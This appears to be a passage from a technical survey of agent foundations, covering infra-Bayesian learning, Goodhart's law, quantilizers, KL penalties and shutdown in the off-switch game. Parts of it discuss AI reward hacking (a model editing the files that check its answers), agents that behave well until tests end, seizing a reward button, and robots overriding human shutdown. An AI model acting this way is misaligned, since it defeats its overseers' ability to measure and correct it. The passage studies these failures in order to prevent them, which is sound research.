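A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a single policy that, under every hypothesis in the class, does nearly as well in the long run as the best policy for that hypothesis is guaranteed to do. In the betting example, suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that every even bit is the opposite of the one before. It can start by betting that each even bit repeats the one before, and switch if it loses. At worst it loses $1 where it could have won $1, so its total shortfall is $2, however long the game lasts. The class is learnable even though neither hypothesis describes the odd bits.

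Some classes of hypotheses are not learnable. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons. Under one hypothesis the left button destroys the world, and under the other the right button does, so no policy is good under both. Using sets of hypotheses removes the need for a complete true model, but it doesn't protect an agent from irreversible mistakes made while learning.

### Representing Newcomb's problem

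These hypotheses describe how the world responds to actions, while the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to the agent's policy. One can split the problem into two models, each with a fixed prediction, but a simple worst-case rule then recommends taking both boxes. Taking both guarantees $1,000, while taking one yields nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both.

Diffractor solves this with the Nirvana trick. Whenever the agent's action contradicts the prediction built into a model, the agent receives an infinite reward in that model. An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the agent in effect ignores every combination in which the predictor is wrong.

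| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The trick fails if the prediction concerns a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. But in the model where the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both when the large box is full, that box is empty, so the agent takes both and gets $1,000, and nothing it does contradicts the prediction. The worst case is therefore $1,000, the same as for always taking both, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better policy.

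The problem is solved if the predictor has a small chance of filling the box by mistake, because the agent will then sometimes see a full box and contradict the wrong prediction. Any chance of an infinite reward makes the expected reward infinite, so the model with the wrong prediction is no longer the worst case. Infra-Bayesianism can therefore handle predictors that respond to what an agent would do, as long as every relevant situation has some chance of arising.

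The infinite reward looks contrived. Diffractor at first regarded it as a hack that happened to work, but later reported that it follows directly from the most elegant version of the mathematics.

### What ordinary learners do in such environments

Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) proves that when the environment can respond to the learner's policy, such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is best given that the agent follows that policy.

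One-boxing is not ratifiable. Suppose the opaque box contains $10 or nothing, the transparent box contains $1, and a perfect predictor reads the learner's policy. If the learner takes only the opaque box with probability $p$, the predictor fills that box with probability $p$. One-boxing then earns $10p$ on average, and two-boxing earns $10p+1$. Two-boxing looks better by $1 at every value of $p$, so the learner moves towards it and ends up with $1 per round instead of $10.

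A ratifiable policy always exists, but Bell and colleagues also found environments in which a learner normally can't converge to one, and so never settles on any policy.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), an early experiment, found that unmodified learners chose the action with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. This need not conflict with the later theorem, because the result depends on what the predictor tracks. The learner comes to prefer one-boxing if the prediction usually matches the particular action it takes, because one-boxing is then followed by higher rewards, but it ends up taking both boxes if the prediction depends only on its policy.

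Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on the $10 version with predictors of varying accuracy. It took one box when the accuracy was above 55% and both when it was below, which is optimal. They gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance and let its model depend directly on its policy, so it had nothing to learn. As they acknowledge, an agent that follows evidential decision theory would also take one box. The experiment checks that the program works, but it doesn't show that a robust agent can discover the right policy by itself.

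### How fast a robust agent can learn

Learnability only requires an agent to do well eventually. Appel and Kosoy prove bounds on how long this takes. In each round, the agent chooses an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$ and a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. A model $M$ maps each action $a$ to a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. The environment may use a different distribution in $M(a)$ every round, and which one it uses may depend on everything the agent has done so far.

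Let $f^M(a)$ be the worst-case expected reward of action $a$ under $M$. The regret of an algorithm $\pi$ over $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\,\models\,M}\Big(T\cdot\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,o_t)\Big]\Big),$$

where $\theta\models M$ means that the environment $\theta$ stays within the sets that $M$ allows. The benchmark is the best reward that $M$ guarantees, not the best the agent could have done with hindsight. Earlier work had shown that regret measured with hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Several models may be true at once, and low regret on all of them gives the agent at least the best guarantee that any of them offers.

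The difficulty of a class of models $\mathcal{H}$ depends on a quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. For a current forecast $\overline{M}$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\min_{p}\ \max_{w}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max f^M-f^{\overline M}(a)\big]\ :\ \mathbb{E}\big[D^2(\overline M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

Here $p$ is the agent's randomised choice of action, and $w$ assigns weights that sum to at most 1 to the models in $\mathcal{H}$. The distance $D$ measures how far the forecast is from the nearest distribution in the model's set, and is zero if the forecast is in the set. An action is useful if it earns a high reward or its result would show that the forecast is wrong. The coefficient is the most reward the agent can miss under models that its chosen actions barely distinguish from its forecast. It is "fuzzy" because it has no sharp cutoff. A model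 at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, but with half the weight.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm makes a forecast in each round and picks the $p$ that minimises this quantity. Its regret is at most about $2T$ times the largest value of the coefficient over all forecasts, plus terms for forecasting errors. The table shows how regret grows with $T$ if those errors are small, ignoring logarithms.

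| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | None proved |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

Regret that grows like $T^{1/2}$ is about 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. The upper and lower bounds don't match, but they still separate learnable classes from unlearnable ones. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and good forecasts are possible, some algorithm has regret that grows no faster than a power of $T$ with exponent below 1. No algorithm achieves this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$.

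The forecasts come from a prediction market, as in logical induction. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the market's forecasts keep falling outside the model's sets. The market adjusts its odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can profit forever. With 1,000 models, the total squared error relative to a true model stays below about 12.2 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

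Accuracy in this sense is not enough. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some arm, the arm yields 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the model but too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

They apply the theory to two cases. In robust linear bandits, a point in a $Z$-dimensional space determines the credal set for each action. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gave a regret bound proportional to $Z^2\sqrt{T}$, which they improve to one proportional to $Z\sqrt{T}$.

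The other case is a robust Markov decision process with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of length $H$. The new bound is $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ up to logarithms, while the best earlier bound grows as $T^{2/3}$. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is lower only once $T$ exceeds about $S^7A$, with rewards on the same scale and ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 40 million episodes.

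### The trap experiment

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. When they gave it a single model, its choices matched a Bayesian agent's exactly in four test environments, as the theory requires. Their main test of learning is a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent isn't told which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm sometimes gives a reward of −1,000.

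The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior about which arm is better, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe. The Bayesian agents also have a prior about whether the world is safe, and that prior is either correct or badly wrong. "Greedy" agents always take the action that currently looks best, and the others use Thompson sampling.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
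|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

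In risky worlds, the robust agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the correct prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In safe worlds, its median regret is about 100 times the greedy Bayesian's. These figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which the robust agent pulls the worse arm 99 times, for a total reward of about 30 instead of a possible 70. If we treat the medians as rough averages, the robust agent does better on average than the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior only when more than about 6% of worlds are risky.

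The comparison also depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior is. The regret figures imply that the trap goes off in about 1% of pulls, so the better-paying arm loses an average of 9.3 per pull in a risky world. A Bayesian that could identify the arms would avoid the better-paying one if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%. The robust agent's advantage is therefore over agents that are confidently wrong, and a moderately cautious prior would provide much of the same protection.

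### Is the worst case too cautious?

Infra-Bayesian agents take the worst case only within each hypothesis. An agent that always assumed the worst might never do anything useful, since almost any action could be followed by a stroke or a meteor strike. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent assigns 95% probability to an ordinary bandit and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything at all may happen. Every action has a worst case of 0 under the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis doesn't affect the agent's choice, and the agent plays the bandit as usual.

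A hypothesis that predicts disaster affects the agent's choice if some actions would limit the damage. If the agent assigns disaster a prior probability of 5%, it takes only precautions that sacrifice little reward when no disaster occurs. But if its credal set includes the disaster hypothesis, as in the trap experiment, the agent may give up most of its reward to guard against disaster.

One critic imagined that an agent that understands all of physics except one particle might treat data from a particle experiment as the work of an adversary, and blow up the laboratory. The reply is that an infra-Bayesian agent has specific hypotheses as well as broad ones, and learns to rely on those that hold, rather than starting with Knightian uncertainty about everything it can't explain. In the two-arm example, the agent ignores arm 1 however often it pays, because its only hypothesis is the pair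 of ranges. If it also had the hypothesis that arm 1 always pays with a probability of at least 0.6, it would try that arm, and keep using it as long as the results supported the hypothesis.

This reply makes the agent's behaviour depend on which sets it starts with. Small changes in a set can matter as much as changes in a prior. If arm 2's range began at 0.25 instead of 0.4, the robust agent would switch to arm 1. Widening a set makes it more likely to contain the truth but weakens its guarantees. Kosoy suggests starting from a prior that favours simple hypotheses and replacing each hypothesis that is too complex to use with a simpler set that contains it. The agent still needs at least one true hypothesis. The set of all distributions is always true, but it guarantees nothing. The useful assumption is that the world has some simple regularities the agent can exploit, which is much weaker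 than realizability.

Instead of considering only the worst case in a set, an agent could, for example, give weight $t$ to the worst case and $1-t$ to the best. But for any choice this rule makes, there is another credal set for which the ordinary worst-case rule makes the same choice. The argument for the worst-case rule is that it guarantees the agent at least the worst-case value if the truth is anywhere in the set, whereas a best-case rule gives no comparable guarantee.

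### The cost of computing

Aryal and colleagues' program stores only the corners of each set, which keeps the computation manageable. This is enough because the worst case always occurs at a corner and updating never creates new corners. The program handles problems with a single state, a few outcomes and a small number of hypotheses. Its regret grows in proportion to time, unlike that of Appel and Kosoy's algorithm.

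Appel and Kosoy don't claim that their algorithm is efficient. It has to search over all models and all randomised choices in every round, and in a Markov decision process each choice is a whole policy for the episode. It is an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ in a robust Markov decision process. Such an algorithm exists for the related problem of learning a two-player game, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's moves, which is rarely possible when the "opponent" is everything the agent doesn't understand about its world.

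## Optimising an imperfect measure of the goal

An infra-Bayesian agent allows for errors in its model of the world, but it takes its utility function as given. That function can be wrong too, especially if the agent received it from someone else. An agent that hands its goal to a more capable successor faces a problem that Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation. The successor may be a machine that people build, an improved version of the agent, or the same agent after years of learning. Even if the first agent can trust the successor's reasoning, it still has to convey what it wants.

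Whoever sets an optimiser's goal usually can't write it out in full, so they give the optimiser a proxy, a measure that correlates with the goal in familiar cases. A weak optimiser chooses among familiar options, where the proxy and the goal mostly agree. A strong optimiser searches many more options for the highest score, which favours options whose score overstates their true value. People call this effect Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

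### Four forms of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four forms of Goodhart's law in 2018. Regressional Goodhart occurs because a proxy contains noise. If you pick a basketball team by height alone, your players will probably be better than average, but less exceptional in ability than in height.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches options unlike those in which the proxy correlated with the goal. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example that we can read as a language model with three possible answers to a question. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true quality of 0.4. The proxy scores the three answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It looks reliable because it ranks the two common answers correctly, but a maximiser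 picks the third answer, which is the worst.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Carrying an umbrella, for instance, doesn't make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned proxy may reward length, and optimising the proxy then produces longer answers that are no better.

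Adversarial Goodhart occurs when an agent manipulates the measure, as when students with enough at stake cheat in an exam. It can occur without an outside rival, because a large enough space of strategies will contain some that game the measure. Such strategies are hard to catch in tests, since a manipulator has reason to behave well until the tests are over. Demski and Garrabrant expect the adversarial form to appear last as optimisation gets stronger, after the regressional, causal and extremal forms.

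### Normal errors

Let $V$ be an option's true value, $X$ the error and $U=V+X$ the proxy score, each measured from its own average. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Given a score of $u$, the value and the error are interchangeable, so each accounts for half of the score on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\frac{u}{2}$$

If the average score on a test of this kind is 100, someone who scores 130 has an expected true ability of 115. Choosing higher scorers still helps, but only half as much as the scores suggest.

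Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian estimate, which accounts for the noise, removes this predictable disappointment and sometimes improves the choice. Suppose true values have a variance of 1, and a faulty instrument adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. A reading of 11 almost certainly means a true value of 1, while a reading of −8 almost certainly means a true value of 2, so the option with the lower reading is better. But the estimate is often too hard to compute, and it can be trusted only under realizability.

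Errors may also depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that if $V$ and $X$ are jointly normal with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, the average true value of options scoring above a high threshold $m$ is about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

They assume that the true value varies more than the error, which keeps this fraction positive. Without that assumption, even normally distributed errors can make optimisation harmful. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the fraction is −1/4, so higher scores predict lower true values.

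### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. If the errors in a measure are heavy-tailed, extreme errors are common enough to account for most of the extreme scores.

Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an independent error. The true value is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ for any $x$ of at least 1. An option with value 10 scores above 20 if its error exceeds 10, which has a probability of 1/100. An option with value 0 needs an error above 20, which has a probability of 1/400. Four in five of the options scoring above 20 therefore have value 10, and the average value of this group is 8. As the threshold rises further, the average falls towards 5, which is the average for all options.

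| Minimum proxy score | None | 11 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 5 | 9.9 | 8 | 5.5 | 5.05 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value returns to its level without selection. If the error's tail instead shrinks faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

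El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when optimising the proxy further is useless and strong when it is harmful. For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest selecting at least a fraction $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the options, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and goal. This minimum is the top 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

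They also simulated a recommender system whose users come to prefer whatever they have already watched. The proxy underestimated this effect, but its correlation with the true goal was still 0.8 across possible settings of the system. The setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best of 100,000 settings.

The effect of optimisation depends on how the error relates to the true value, as well as on how heavy the error's tail is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the tail is heaviest for the worst options, optimisation can make the expected true value fall without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a case in which large errors tend to go with low true values and a lighter tail makes the true value fall faster.

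### Quantilizers

If strong optimisation separates the proxy from the goal, an agent could optimise less. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact definition. Rank the actions by proxy score, keep the highest-ranked ones until their total base probability is $q$, and divide each one's probability by $q$. (If an action straddles the cutoff, only part of its probability counts.)

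The quantilizer's probability $Q(a)$ of taking any action $a$ is therefore at most $D(a)/q$, where $D(a)$ is the base probability. Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the hidden cost of the action, meaning whatever harm the proxy leaves out. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \sum_a\frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

Suppose a person takes a disastrous action once in a million decisions, at a cost of $1 million, and no other action has a hidden cost. The base distribution then has an expected cost of $1 per decision. With $q=0.01$, the quantilizer takes the disastrous action at most once in 10,000 decisions, so its expected cost is at most $100 per decision. If the disastrous action had the highest proxy score, a maximiser would take it every time.

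No other method with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy score. If a method takes some action more than $1/q$ times as often as the base does, the whole hidden cost might lie in that action, which would break the bound. The guarantee therefore caps each action's probability at $D(a)/q$. Under that cap, an agent maximises its expected proxy score by giving the highest-scoring actions their maximum probability first, which is quantilizing.

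Drawing 100 actions from the base distribution and taking the best-scoring one also satisfies the bound for $q=0.01$, since the chance that any given action is among the 100 is at most 100 times its base probability. But someone still has to supply the base distribution, and in a comment in a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought, an author describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

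A smaller $q$ isn't always better. Suppose proxy scores average 50 over the base, 80 over its top 10% and 90 over its top 1%, and the base's expected hidden cost is 1. The guaranteed true value is 50 − 1 = 49 for imitating the base, 80 − 10 = 70 for $q=0.1$, and 90 − 100 = −10 for $q=0.01$.

### Where the guarantee fails

The bound assumes that no action's true value is far above its proxy score. Without this assumption, hidden benefits in the base distribution's low-scoring actions could offset hidden harms in its high-scoring ones, making the base look safe on average. A quantilizer would then discard the benefits and keep the harms. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If only the harms are limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising.

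*When to Use Quantilization* points out that adding a reward for imitation to the proxy doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that maximises the combined score tends to settle on one action, which may do enormous harm that the score doesn't measure.

Repeated use weakens the bound. Suppose a disaster happens only if the agent takes the same rare action twice in a row, and the base takes it 1% of the time. The base causes the disaster once in 10,000 pairs of decisions. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ may take that action every time, so its risk can be 10,000 times the base's. Over $n$ decisions, the factor can reach $(1/q)^n$. An agent could restore the original bound by quantilizing once over whole plans, but a plan of 1,000 decisions from the top 1% may differ little from an ordinary one. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* treats the hidden cost as an unknown penalty on the reward at each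 step, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the best policy in that case.

The guarantee is also useless if the base distribution is dangerous. If people cause a disaster in 1% of their decisions, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ may cause one in every decision.

Another problem is that an agent that only wants a good enough result may get it by building a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if that action is very unlikely under its base distribution. This protection is weaker where people routinely hand their work to powerful optimisers. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor, so the method probably doesn't tile.

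Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately poor proxies, using 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per game. In all three, ordinary reinforcement learners exploited the proxy for high scores, and the quantilizers achieved better true scores. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, where a simulated robot hops forward, and only at $q=0.01$. In Video Pinball, the one game where the theory offered a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

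### When to stop

A reinforcement learner improves its policy gradually, so it could stop before further gains on the proxy start to work against the goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains when it should stop. The paper represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a many-sided solid, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward rises.

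Suppose you are walking in a fenced field. The proxy measures how far north you get, while the true goal is to get as far as possible in the direction 30° east of north. Walking north makes progress on both. At the fence, you turn and follow it as long as this takes you further north. If the fence runs 70° west of north, you still gain a little on the proxy, but you are now walking 100° away from the true direction and moving backwards on the true goal.

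You can lose progress toward the true goal only if the fence turns you more than 60° from north, and each step then gains less than half as much on the proxy as at the start. In general, if the angle between proxy and goal is at most $\theta$, the learner should stop when its proxy gain per unit of distance falls below $\sin\theta$ times the maximum rate, or half the maximum when $\theta=30°$. Of the policies along the learner's path, the one where it stops has the best worst case over all true rewards within $\theta$ of the proxy.

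Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and decision trees, with randomly generated true rewards and proxies at various angles from them. In 19.3% of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most of the possible true rewards would have kept rising after the stopping point. The rule also depends on $\theta$, and if the true angle is larger than assumed, the result may be as bad as with no rule.

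### When penalties fail

Developers who train language models on human ratings usually keep the optimisation in check with a penalty. They fit a reward model to the ratings, then train the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model $\pi$ has moved from the original $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the known result that the best policy gives each output $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{U(x)/\beta}$. For the three answers above, the formula gives these results.

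| Penalty strength β | Best answer | Worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 69% | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

A moderate penalty works well here, but finding the right strength requires some knowledge of true quality.

When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can fail at any strength. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy score and almost no KL divergence from the original model, yet are no better than it. Suppose the original model produces outputs with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and the new policy raises this to $10/t$. That adds about 10 or more to the average proxy score. The divergence is about 0.08 for $t$ = 1,000 and about 0.00015 for $t$ = 1,000,000, so the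 more extreme policy incurs a smaller penalty. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the penalty works, and relaxing it raises true value without limit if true value has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models on 30,000 random strings and 16,000 generated texts to see which case applies in practice. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about those two models, but errors in practice are probably not independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why such training has worked.

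### Theorems and tests in 2026

A penalty can also hold back useful learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training on tasks that a program checks automatically. In that setting, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Training was already suppressing hacks, and the penalty pulled the model back towards its original behaviour.

Penalising hacks directly worked better in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where a model can solve a number puzzle or edit the files that check its answer. As the penalty for detected editing increased, one model's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on one separate set of coding tasks and from 14% to 3% on another. The method needs a detector, which is simple when every hack changes a file, but few hacks are so easy to recognise.

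*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that training a model on a proxy reward for legal reasoning increased the surface features the proxy rewarded but lowered accuracy on 84 test cases. The model mostly stopped giving answers in the required form. It may have kept its legal reasoning ability, since it was slightly more accurate on the few questions it did answer.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable maximiser of a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that optimising a proxy with little information can still improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. This supports the idea behind quantilizers and early stopping, but it doesn't establish how limited a particular system's capabilities must be.

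In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that the true score peaks and then falls as a model is optimised against a proxy, but they warned that this pattern might not hold once models can manipulate the proxy on purpose. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that their "true" score came from another reward model, so their curves don't directly measure human judgement.

### An agent that is unsure of its goal

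Another approach is to let the successor learn the goal instead of giving it a fixed proxy. If programmers reward an agent like AIXI by pressing a button, the agent will get the most reward by seizing the button, a problem known as wireheading. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that judge a plan by their current estimate of the goal. Such an agent has no reason to seize the button, because doing so has no value under its current estimate.

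*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) argues that the agent must also remain uncertain about the goal. It starts from the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, do nothing, or defer to a human who may switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. On average, acting is worth 2, while deferring to a perfectly rational human is worth 6, because the human permits the action only if it is good.

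If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, deferring is worth $6-10e$, so the robot still defers as long as $e$ is below 40%. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth only $10(1-e)$, so it overrides any human who might make a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot stays under supervision only if it models its uncertainty about what the human wants.

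Their argument for incomplete preferences concerns options that a person can't compare. People who rate language models' answers usually have to pick a winner. Someone forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently each time. This can make them look irrational to the robot and weaken its reason to defer to them. The robot should therefore allow for cases where neither option is better and the two aren't equally good.

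Elliott Thornley proved that, under standard assumptions, an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and will try to influence the outcome. Benavoli and colleagues propose that the agent's preference should depend on the human's instruction, and that obeying the instruction should take absolute priority over the task. This violates the Archimedean property, which says that enough of a small good can always outweigh a large one. If obeying were worth 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 would justify disobedience, but no task can justify it when obeying has absolute priority.

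If obeying shutdown instructions has absolute priority over the task, an agent must choose a plan with a 99.99999% chance of obeying a future instruction over one with a 99.9999% chance, however much worse the first plan is at the task. If almost every action slightly affects that chance, the task would hardly ever influence the agent's choices. A designer could make the agent ignore small differences, but would then have to choose a threshold.

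Uncertainty is also necessary but not sufficient. A robot that learns from human behaviour may become confident and stop deferring, and it will do harm if it has learned the wrong thing. Demski and Garrabrant compare helping a much less capable agent to helping a toddler, who can seem to want almost anything if you ask the right questions. A learner might also make its task easier by changing what people want, for example with a drug that makes them care only about the drug. What people say and do is a proxy for what they value, and a strong enough optimiser can exploit it like any other proxy. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for shutdown that depends on the instruction is simple to state but hard to learn from data about people's choices.

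## Whether theories of agency are advancing faster than theories of robustness

Theories of agency describe how an agent should reason and choose. Theories of robustness seek guarantees that an agent will tolerate errors in its goal, its model of the world or its inputs. For example, an agent that stays unsure of its goal can tolerate some mistakes by the people who built it. If theories of agency advance faster, people may learn to build a capable agent before they can predict what it will do when something is slightly wrong. Which is advancing faster depends on whether progress means new theorems, methods that a computer can run, or use on real systems.

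### How MIRI divided the work

MIRI's technical agenda, later titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), describes three challenges. The first is to design highly reliable agents, which would pursue whatever goals they are given, even in situations their programmers never imagined. The second is to design error-tolerant agents, which would let programmers correct their own mistakes, whereas an ordinary goal-seeking agent would have reason to deceive them. The third is value specification, or working out which goals to give an agent.

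Four of the agenda's six topics come under reliable design: world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Soares and Fallenstein explained that reliable design offered the most questions on which researchers could make immediate progress. They also left out problems that many people were already working on, such as program verification. MIRI's long list of results about agency is therefore partly due to which problems it picked, and is little evidence of how robustness theory was progressing elsewhere.

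The division between agency and robustness isn't clean either. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It could not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. They treat the case as a reason to study reliable design, but it is equally an example of a guarantee that fails because the real environment differs from the model.

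### What robustness theory has proved about learned systems

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture it had got right. Researchers proposed many defences, and stronger attacks broke most of them. This led to work on certificates, which are proofs that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's label.

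The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. It adds random noise to a picture many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the commonest label. Suppose the noise in each pixel value is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the commonest label appears with probability $p>1/2$. Then no change to the picture of length less than

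$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. With $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 0.64 for $p=0.9$ and 1.16 for $p=0.99$.

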